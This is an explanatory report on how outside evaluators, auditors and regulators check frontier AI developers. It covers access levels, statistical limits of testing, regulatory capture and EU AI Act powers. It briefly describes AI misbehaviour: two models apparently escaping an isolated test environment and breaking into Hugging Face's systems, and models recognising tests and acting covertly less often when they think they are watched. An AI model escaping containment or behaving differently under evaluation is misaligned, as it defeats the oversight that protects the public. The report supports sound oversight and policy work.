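# What outside evaluators and regulators can see inside AI companies, and how their oversight can be captured

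## Who checks AI companies from outside, and why do they depend on the companies' information?

Frontier developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, write up the results and tell the public what precautions they have taken. Fairly few outsiders check these claims. They work at non-profit research groups, consulting firms, government testing centres and regulators' offices, and most of them rely on information that the company under examination has chosen to share.

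The case for outside oversight is that a developer judging its own model has a commercial interest in the verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that pursue capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release, and notes that this pressures internal safety teams to sign off early. The companies accept a version of this argument. OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason it brings in outside testers.

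### The kinds of overseer

External evaluators are organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety evidence. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies, among other things, how much AI systems can do without human help. SecureBio, also a non-profit, tests what models can do in biology. Apollo Research looks for models that might covertly work against their developers' intentions. It is one of four evaluators in ITPro's November 2026 report *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Faculty, a commercial evaluator, is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

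None of these groups can force a developer to give them access. They get it by agreement, on terms they have to negotiate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, writes that developers engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", but the developers also judge which times and depths those are.

Governments have set up testing institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These too depend largely on the companies' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary, and Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that three more companies agreed to let CAISI test models before release.

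The American centre has the odd job of both examining the AI industry's products and defending the industry abroad. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the government renamed it in 2026, making its initials CAISSI. Its duties, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include leading tests of models for national security risks and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

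Unlike all of these, regulators and law officers can compel companies to act. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the European Union's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. In the United States, the states have been more active than the federal government. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he calls risky. Evaluators have no comparable power. If they dislike what they find, they can stop working with the company or, if their contract allows, publish.

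### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use these three words loosely, which can hide how much somebody has checked. Brundage and colleagues give each word a distinct definition.

Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. For example, SecureBio evaluated the biology capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. The result describes what the model did under the test conditions.

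Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true. The claim might be a single number, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model, or a long argument. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a risk report, which is a developer's own assessment of its models' dangers and its safeguards, about sabotage by its models. METR then checked the report's reasoning, using information that readers of the published report didn't have. It received the unredacted text, an unredacted draft of a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

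An audit is broader and more systematic. A qualified third party uses non-public information to examine a company's activities, records, technology and claims against a stated standard. If a developer has promised to test every new model before its own staff may use it, for example, that promise would be the standard. An auditor might never query the model, but would check the test logs and the dates on which staff first got access, and ask the engineers about any gaps.

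Full audits of this kind are still mostly an ambition. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with the auditor getting more access and taking less on trust at each higher level. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice in AI at the lowest level. An auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

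In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a document at the White House promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, NPR reports. Because the wording allows either one, a company could hire somebody to run a few tests on one model and claim to have kept the promise, even though nobody had looked at its practices.

Some of the work outsiders do for AI companies hardly counts as checking. The Frontier Model Forum lists "supplementation" among the uses of third parties, meaning that they lend the developer specialist skills or extra staff. The research company Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four partners, will analyse models during training. ITPro reports that Goodfire will publish findings, but that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. This work is useful and may well make the models safer, but it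 does not give outsiders an independent assessment.

### Why a finished product reveals little

Anyone with a subscription can test a chatbot, and most third-party assessment starts from public products and documents. Brundage and colleagues call such work valuable but insufficient. One limitation is that the riskiest model may not be publicly available. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models in a supposedly isolated environment when they gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI had not released one of the two to the public, so tests of OpenAI's public products that month would not have covered it.

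Safeguards also hide some of a model's abilities from outside testers. Developers train public models to decline certain requests, such as those about weapons, and add filters on top. A tester who gets a refusal knows that the safeguards caught that request, but not whether the underlying model could have helped. The tester therefore cannot say what would happen if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the model. Some customers already get versions with fewer guardrails.

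Very different processes can lead a model to the same output. A model may do badly on a test of dangerous skills because it lacks the skills or because it recognised the test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching. To tell whether a model lacks the skills or recognised the test, an evaluator would also want to see, say, its intermediate reasoning or some record of how the company trained it.

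Outside evaluators also need the company's own records, because examining a product doesn't reveal the times it misbehaved in the laboratory. METR has proposed investigating incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Investigators would need the developer's cooperation for all of this. US federal guidance from October 2026 asks companies to notify the government of such incidents, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the practices as voluntary.

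California's lawsuit against OpenAI is partly about outsiders' dependence on company information. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents" at OpenAI, and he alleges that nobody outside can tell the true extent of the company's violations because it has not been transparent. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI replied that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since July, and that every major laboratory faces the same problem. These are the claims of opposing parties, but even a state attorney general had to acknowledge in his complaint that he did not know the full facts.

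Companies have some good reasons for withholding information. A detailed account of how a model might help with a chemical weapon would help someone build one, and a full description of a safeguard makes it easier to break. Trade secrets are a harder case. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Publishing more would help, but someone outside the company would still need to see the material that should stay private.

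### Information asymmetry and regulatory capture

AI developers know more about their systems than their overseers do. Economists call this an information asymmetry, where one party knows more than the other about something that matters to both. One result is that careful companies go unrewarded, because customers can't tell a company that pays for expensive safety work from a careless rival that makes the same claims but spends less. Brundage and colleagues cite this as one reason for credible audits.

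Developers do not fully understand their own models, and several researchers told NPR that test results often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world. But developers do have the evidence, the machines and the people who were present during development. Outsiders know more about some subjects. The Frontier Model Forum points out that testing in classified areas may need data or expertise that the companies lack. Information therefore has to go both ways, and a government expert who explains what worries her about a biological weapon also tells the company what she will look for.

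Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's own actions repeatedly turn its oversight away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. The word "regulatory" is a little narrow, because private evaluators and auditors can be captured too. An evaluator who agrees with a company because the company is right has not been captured, and a single lenient report does not amount to capture. Political interference is a separate problem unless the industry is behind it. When officials at CAISSI began reporting informally to the White House, critics who spoke to the Associated Press worried both that decisions would be politicised and that someone might mute findings in deference to the technology companies.

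The definition of capture doesn't require a bribe or even a bad motive. Scholars disagree about how capture works, but an overseer can drift towards the industry's view even when everyone involved behaves honestly. This can happen when the overseer hears only the company's account of a problem, or learns the subject only from the company's former employees.

### Access on the company's terms

Outside overseers therefore need substantial access to an AI developer to check its claims, but when that access depends on the developer's goodwill, they have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

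METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. It has other funding, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Yet METR disclosed in a report quoted by NPR that its work with non-public models and its free use of the companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." Independent funding does not remove this incentive, because only a model's developer can give METR access to it before release.

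The terms of outside evaluations show that evaluators need AI companies more than the companies need them. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI was about to release for anyone to download and modify. The agreement required METR to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval, and OpenAI had set guidelines on which recommendations were in scope. SecureBio agreed to five business days with Astra and got four, although an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty, according to a standard that several evaluators have adopted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The companies also choose who evaluates them. Anthropic named Accenture as the first outside firm to place evaluators inside the company, and Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic pays for that work and already runs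 a joint business group with Accenture.

None of this proves that evaluators soften their criticism, and there is evidence that they often don't. METR made 17 recommendations on the gpt-oss experiments. In 2026 its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR reported new vulnerabilities both times. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Access that depends on a company's goodwill clearly produces some unwelcome findings, but the public can't tell how many other criticisms evaluators softened or never looked for.

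Kokotajlo proposes a law that would require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Evaluators would then no longer depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, but overseers would still be short of experts, most of whom have worked with the industry or have friends in it. METR has disclosed that some staff on one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI laboratory staff. Robin Bloomfield, who worked in nuclear safety before he helped the British government with AI evaluations, told NPR that an overseer needs people with expertise, and that this will probably mean "their careers have crossed".

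## What must outsiders see to check a developer's safety claims?

A law guaranteeing outside evaluations, as Kokotajlo proposes, would have to specify what the evaluators get to see. "Access" can mean anything from having an ordinary chatbot account to working alongside the company's engineers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time to do the work.

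With more access, evaluators are less likely to miss a dangerous ability (a false negative), or to report an ability the model doesn't have or exaggerate one it does (a false positive). False negatives are usually the bigger worry, because they may lead a company to release a dangerous model.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 300 times to write working code for a certain cyberattack, and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance p of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. When p is 1%, that is about 4.9%. A model with a success rate above 1% would therefore fail all 300 attempts less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate. In general, the upper bound after n attempts without a success is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

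A 1% success rate can still be dangerous, because somebody who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper bound on the success rate down to 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts. Many services limit how many requests a user can send in a given period, and at a limit of, say, 100 attempts a day, the test would take a month. Charnock and colleagues warn that such rate limits on commercial products can stop evaluators from getting statistically significant results.

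The bound also applies only to what the evaluator tested. Suppose the model alone succeeds half the time, but a filter stops 99.5% of attempts. The combined success rate is 0.25%, so the evaluator has a 47% chance of seeing no success in 300 attempts. The 1% bound is then correct for the product with its filter on, but anyone who gets round the filter or steals the model would succeed half the time.

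Weak prompting causes a similar mistake. The evaluator has measured how often the model succeeds with the evaluator's prompts, and a more skilled attacker may have better ones. Repeating one poor prompt 300 times gives a good estimate of how often that prompt works, but very little evidence of what the model can do.

The model may also change after the test. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this problem "configuration drift". A developer can keep the same underlying model but give it a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model, and any of these may change the success rate. If the developer doesn't announce the change, outsiders may keep relying on a bound that no longer holds. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors build a statistical signature of the model they tested to check whether customers are getting the same model.

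### Access to the model

Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs to a model and read its outputs. It can include much more than the public product offers. Charnock and colleagues include pre-release access, copies of the model saved at different points in training, and "helpful-only" versions, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator may also be able to switch off the filters and read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering.

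These options largely remove the error caused by safeguards. If a helpful-only model fails a task with its filters off, it most likely lacks the ability or the evaluator prompted it badly. The chain of thought may help evaluators tell which, and sometimes it shows that the model chose not to try.

Grey-box access also lets evaluators see some of the model's internals, such as the probability a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A black-box evaluator sees only the token the system picks. Suppose the model gives a dangerous one-token answer a probability of 0.2%. A black-box evaluator who asked the question 300 times would more likely than not never see that answer, while an evaluator with access to the probabilities could read the 0.2% directly. The calculation is harder for longer tasks, but the probabilities still make estimates more precise for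 the same number of attempts.

Evaluators may also get to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. This can bring out abilities that the developer's safety training suppressed, so it reduces the error caused by weak prompting. Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, but others class it as white-box, so two companies could both promise "grey-box access" and mean different things. This is one reason to welcome the call for a shared vocabulary in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

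White-box access lets evaluators see a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values it computes while handling an input) and its gradients (how the result would shift if any of those numbers changed slightly). A program can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that make the model misbehave, whereas a black-box tester has to use trial and error. Evaluators can also check the activations for signs that the model represents something it doesn't mention in its answer.

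### The evidence that deeper access finds more

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the best-known case for giving auditors more than black-box access. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading private models had relied mainly on black-box access. They mainly argue that a black-box test can prove a failure exists by producing it, but that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove the failure doesn't exist.

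One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor may worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, the auditor can only try many conversations and compare the answers. White-box access also lets the auditor train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is better evidence that the model isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics.

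Casper and colleagues concede that the tools for interpreting activations are imperfect, and that some black-box attacks on language models, including prompts written by people, work about as well as white-box ones. But they claim that white-box methods find additional failures, such as misbehavior triggered by strings of apparent gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to think of.

Black-box testing also has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum an audit needs, because it gives concrete evidence about the system itself. It works on any kind of model, is easy for auditors to repeat, shows how the system would behave in practice, and carries less risk than deeper access. This fits with what Casper and colleagues say, since neither paper proposes doing without black-box tests. There is still disagreement about when an audit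 needs more than these tests.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a direct comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta has published, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove selected knowledge (in this case, biology that someone could misuse) and leave the rest intact. They saved eight versions for each method and added one that another team had released, for a total of 65 models.

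They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks. Five changed only the model's inputs, and six tampered with the model itself, for instance by disturbing its activations or fine-tuning it. If anything, the comparison favored input attacks, because two of the five used gradients to find good inputs, which a black-box evaluator could not do.

The original model correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The most successful unlearning method lowered the score to 26%, roughly what guessing would give. The best input attack raised it only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An evaluator who could change only the inputs would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, when almost all of it was still there.

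The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models in the experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also supplied its own input attack, which it kept hidden from the researchers building the defences. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

The higher scores after fine-tuning on biology papers probably came from knowledge that unlearning had only hidden, rather than from biology the model learned from the papers. The researchers used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and on six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points, which seems too fast for the model to have learned that much biology.

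All the models in the experiment came from one small original, and much larger ones may behave differently. Fine-tuning also tends to overestimate what an attacker could achieve with prompts alone. The higher estimate is realistic for a model whose weights anybody can download, because users can fine-tune it themselves. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, it is closer to a safety margin, and reporting it as the everyday risk would overstate that risk. When Che and colleagues used the attacks to predict a model's worst result under input attacks, adding the tampering results gave a useful but modest improvement in the correlation, from 0.77 to 0.83.

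A newer argument for deeper access starts from Selsam's worry about models that recognise tests. The 3/n rule could fail for such a model, because its behaviour in the 300 attempts would not represent its behaviour in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, calls the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness" and says evaluators should now assume it is always present.

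Apollo's best evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it then acted covertly against its instructions. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reasoning about being in a test seems to have improved the model's behaviour. An evaluator with standard black-box access could not have found this, because it cannot edit the chain of thought.

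Reading the chain of thought may not be enough either. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview, in which the model openly mentioned being in a test in 0.8% of cases, while Anthropic's tools for reading activations found signs of the same awareness in 6.5%. Anthropic's own staff produced these figures with experimental tools, and outsiders can't check them without access to the activations. Apollo therefore proposes "access parity", meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo has a stake in this, since it evaluates models for the leading developers and could do more with deeper access. Still, the proposal seems a reasonable default, because the company's own staff have already found the access useful.

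### How much white-box access outsiders have had

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, meaning models whose weights the developer keeps private. The experimental evidence for deeper access therefore came mostly from open models like Llama. OpenAI had at times given outsiders more limited access, letting them fine-tune its models or see output probabilities, and AISI says both Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

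White-box access does not seem to have become routine since, and Apollo was still asking for it in May. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, states that companies will not grant access to their models' internal computations because they fear exposing trade secrets, and calls the result an impasse.

That claim may be too broad. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its internal systems. According to Reuters, this access is roughly equivalent to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic's staff study model activations, so METR could perhaps study them too, although Anthropic does not share details of the model architecture. Goodfire's work for OpenAI would presumably also involve model internals, but it is hardly an outside check.

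Access can also shrink from one model to the next. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists how deep evaluators' access should be among the questions on which experts have no consensus. According to the paper, testing only a model's outputs misses risks, but nobody has settled how to weigh those missed risks against the danger that deeper access could lead to theft or misuse.

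### Information about the model

An evaluator with all of a model's weights would still struggle to understand the model without knowing how the company built and tested it. Casper and colleagues call access to this kind of information "outside-the-box" access. Charnock and colleagues sort the information into four groups.

Information about training data helps evaluators guess what a model may have learned. If they know that a developer removed papers on dangerous viruses from the data, they can test whether the removal worked, and they know where to look if some papers slipped through. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that appeared to have given evaluators more than general information about training data, such as which topics it had excluded.

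Evaluators also need to know what standing instructions the deployed model receives, what tools it can use and what software lets it carry out long tasks. Without these details, an evaluator could test the model with fewer tools than customers have and underestimate what it can do. If the standing instructions forbid a certain kind of answer, an evaluator who hasn't seen them could also wrongly conclude that the model is unable to give it.

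Outsiders who can see a company's internal test results can compare them with their own. Sometimes they get only an assurance, as when OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. That helps, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. With full reports and transcripts, evaluators could check whether the company used weak prompts or reported only the results it got with safeguards switched on.

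Details of the safeguards help evaluators in a similar way. An evaluator who knows the threshold at which a filter blocks a request, and the weaknesses the company has already found, can test the likely gaps instead of spending days rediscovering known ones. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic itself now says that adequate access must cover its models, how it trained them and how its safeguards work.

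### Time

Charnock and colleagues treat time as a form of access, because a tester who has a model for only a few days can make little use of the other forms. With one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests, build the software that a long task requires or repeat a test that went wrong. Lack of time therefore contributes to false negatives, because evaluators prompt the model poorly, and to false positives, because they don't check surprising results.

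The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had much less time. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, including AISI and Apollo, had a week or less. Short windows continued into 2026, when SecureBio had four days with Astra.

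Longer tests require support from company staff and can delay a release. Developers also often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so an evaluator who starts 20 business days early may produce a careful report on a version that no customer will use. A partial remedy would be to test early and repeat the most important tests on the final version, which requires the company to tell evaluators when the model changes.

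One kind of access can sometimes make up for a lack of another. Output probabilities reduce the number of attempts an evaluator needs, and good documentation saves days of preparation. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, may be very hard to find with queries alone, even if the evaluator has all the training data. And an evaluator with only four days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports.

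### Checking the company

All of this might establish what one model can do and how well its safeguards work. But many safety claims are about the company, and testing a model can't confirm them. For example, a developer may say that it reports serious incidents to its board, or that it won't release a model until certain people have approved it.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's accurate findings about one system can give a wrong picture of the whole company. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, versions customised for particular clients, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the flagship model may accurately report that it is safe while the company runs a riskier one. Security findings can mislead in the same way if a company protects its public service well but its stored model weights badly.

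An auditor therefore needs a list of the company's systems, including those that only staff use, and a way to check that the list is complete. Records of computing power can help, since a large training run uses a lot of it. If a large amount of computing power is unexplained, the company may be keeping poor records or hiding a project. Auditors can't yet check these records very reliably, and in less demanding audits they mostly have to trust the company's figures.

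Incident reports show both the misbehaviour and how the company responded to it, and an evaluator can't reproduce that response in a test. Meeting notes and decision logs can show whether staff reported the problem promptly, and whether managers delayed a release because of it or changed the rule it broke, provided that the company kept such records at the time.

Interviews with staff can reveal problems that a company's records don't show. Suppose the company's policy requires a safety team to approve each release. An auditor could read the policy, then pick several releases and look at the checklists, approval dates and any warnings that staff sent to managers. The paperwork might be in order, but engineers might explain in interviews that approval usually came after the launch date had become public, which would make it close to a formality. METR has proposed that developers allow private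 staff interviews, according to Reuters, presumably because people are unlikely to say this in front of their manager. METR also wants developers to disclose the limits they place on access, so that readers know which claims an evaluator could not check.

### Grading access and grading confidence

Charnock and colleagues combine their three parts into access levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives. The similarly named AI Assurance Levels from Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. In both scales, each level includes what the lower levels provide.

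| Level | What outsiders can examine | Time | What this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including helpful-only versions and chain of thought; general information about training data and internal tests; details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance; finds obvious problems |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, filter responses and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | More targeted tests of abilities and safeguards |
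| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate assessment of a model |
| AAL-1 | Black-box access to several versions of one system, output scores, some internal documents and key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Limited confidence; finds glaring gaps but relies heavily on the company's word |
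| AAL-2 | Grey-box access to key systems, decision records, past incidents and staff from several teams | Months at least | Moderate confidence; finds negligence and selective reporting, but could miss hidden systems or sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Several years | High confidence; finds most concealment and undisclosed major training runs |
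| AAL-4 | Adds tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Continuous | Very high confidence, even against a company that is actively trying to deceive |

An evaluator could have the highest level of access and still offer little assurance about the company, because assurance also depends on how the evaluator uses that access and how much of the company it examines. Suppose a developer gives an outside team white-box access to one model for six weeks, with full reports of its internal tests. That would meet the description of AL3, and the team might produce an excellent account of the model. But it would have seen no decision records and interviewed nobody about how releases happen, so its work would not amount to an AAL-2 audit.

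Charnock and colleagues think companies could already provide AL2 with existing safeguards against leaks. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL3 for big jumps in ability or when the release decision depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

They estimate, very loosely, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a frontier developer. Skilled auditors may be harder to find than the money, and the developer still has to agree to give them access.

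## What information can the law make developers hand over?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to demand documents, answers and access to models from frontier developers, and to fine those that don't comply. California and New York have weaker laws, which make developers publish or report certain information but don't let officials test a model. The British and American testing institutes have no legal power to demand information or access, so they depend on developers to provide it voluntarily.

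Legal disclosure duties vary in strength. When a law requires a company to publish a safety document, the company decides what goes in it. A regulator who can send questions chooses the subject but still relies on the company's answers. Only a regulator with access to the model can check those answers directly.

### Requests for information in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates companies, which it calls "providers", that develop general-purpose models and place them on the European market. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have extra duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year.

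The European Commission's basic tool is a request for information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets it ask for the documentation the Act already requires a provider to draw up, and for any additional information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The additional information is probably more useful, because it could include incident logs, internal test results or the minutes of a meeting about a release. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A company may answer through its lawyers, but it remains responsible if they supply misleading information.

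The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel needs information from a company for its work, the Commission can request it.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The grounds in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include failing to comply with a request, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and withholding access to a model. The word "incomplete" matters because a company could otherwise mislead the Commission with carefully selected true statements. To impose a fine, the Commission has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

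The consequences of ignoring a first request are less clear. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the requests as legally binding, and Article 91 does oblige the provider to supply the information. But Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first ones were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a company risks a fine for not responding only after the Commission has sent a further request.

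According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request about some other AI systems, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission treats general-purpose models the same way, a company with something to hide would be safer staying silent at first, though this would only gain it some time and would presumably attract more attention.

### Access to the model

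The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do it. The AI Office can evaluate a model when the information obtained under Article 91 isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states.

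Article 92 mentions access through an API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model), "further appropriate technical means" and source code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. This makes it much harder for a developer to argue that Article 92 requires little more than black-box access. These powers are close to the "access parity" that Apollo Research wants for outside evaluators, though the access goes to a public authority and the people it appoints.

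The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also specify how quickly the model must respond and how many requests it must handle, so a developer couldn't use a commercial product's rate limits to keep the sample too small.

The Commission can require a company to switch off logging that would record the work of the Commission's evaluators, since the company could otherwise watch the tests and learn which weaknesses they were looking for. The Commission can do this only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company might reasonably object that it needs the same logs to notice if somebody steals the weights, and the regulation contains no guidance on how to settle that conflict.

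The Commission also has to check the independence of any expert it appoints. It must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with that developer or any other over at least the previous 12 months. Most experienced evaluators would have such ties to declare, and the regulation doesn't specify how close a tie has to be to disqualify someone. The developer can also object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

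Experts have to keep the company's secrets and maintain security protocols. In formal proceedings, the Commission may ask a company to justify its claims of secrecy document by document, and to supply a redacted version with a description of what it removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. This should discourage companies from marking everything secret. But the regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings, so the public could learn very little.

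Formal proceedings will probably move more slowly than developers release models. A company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and can ask for extensions. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, and every request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show an infringement. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

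### When a developer may do without outside evaluators

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to evaluate them, but doesn't state that outsiders have to do it. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, simplified this slightly when she told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges these developers to have external experts test their models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from industry and others, contains a clearer commitment to external testing. Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed. A company that hasn't must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

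Under the Code, signatories have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the independent testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full risk assessment, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

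Both exceptions are sensible, but the developer is the first to judge whether the new model is similar enough to the old one and whether the applicants are good enough. Because there are so few evaluation organisations, a company might honestly fail to find one with the right skills. It might also set its standards or timetable so that nobody suitable applies. The AI Office can ask for the records of the search, which may be the best check on this.

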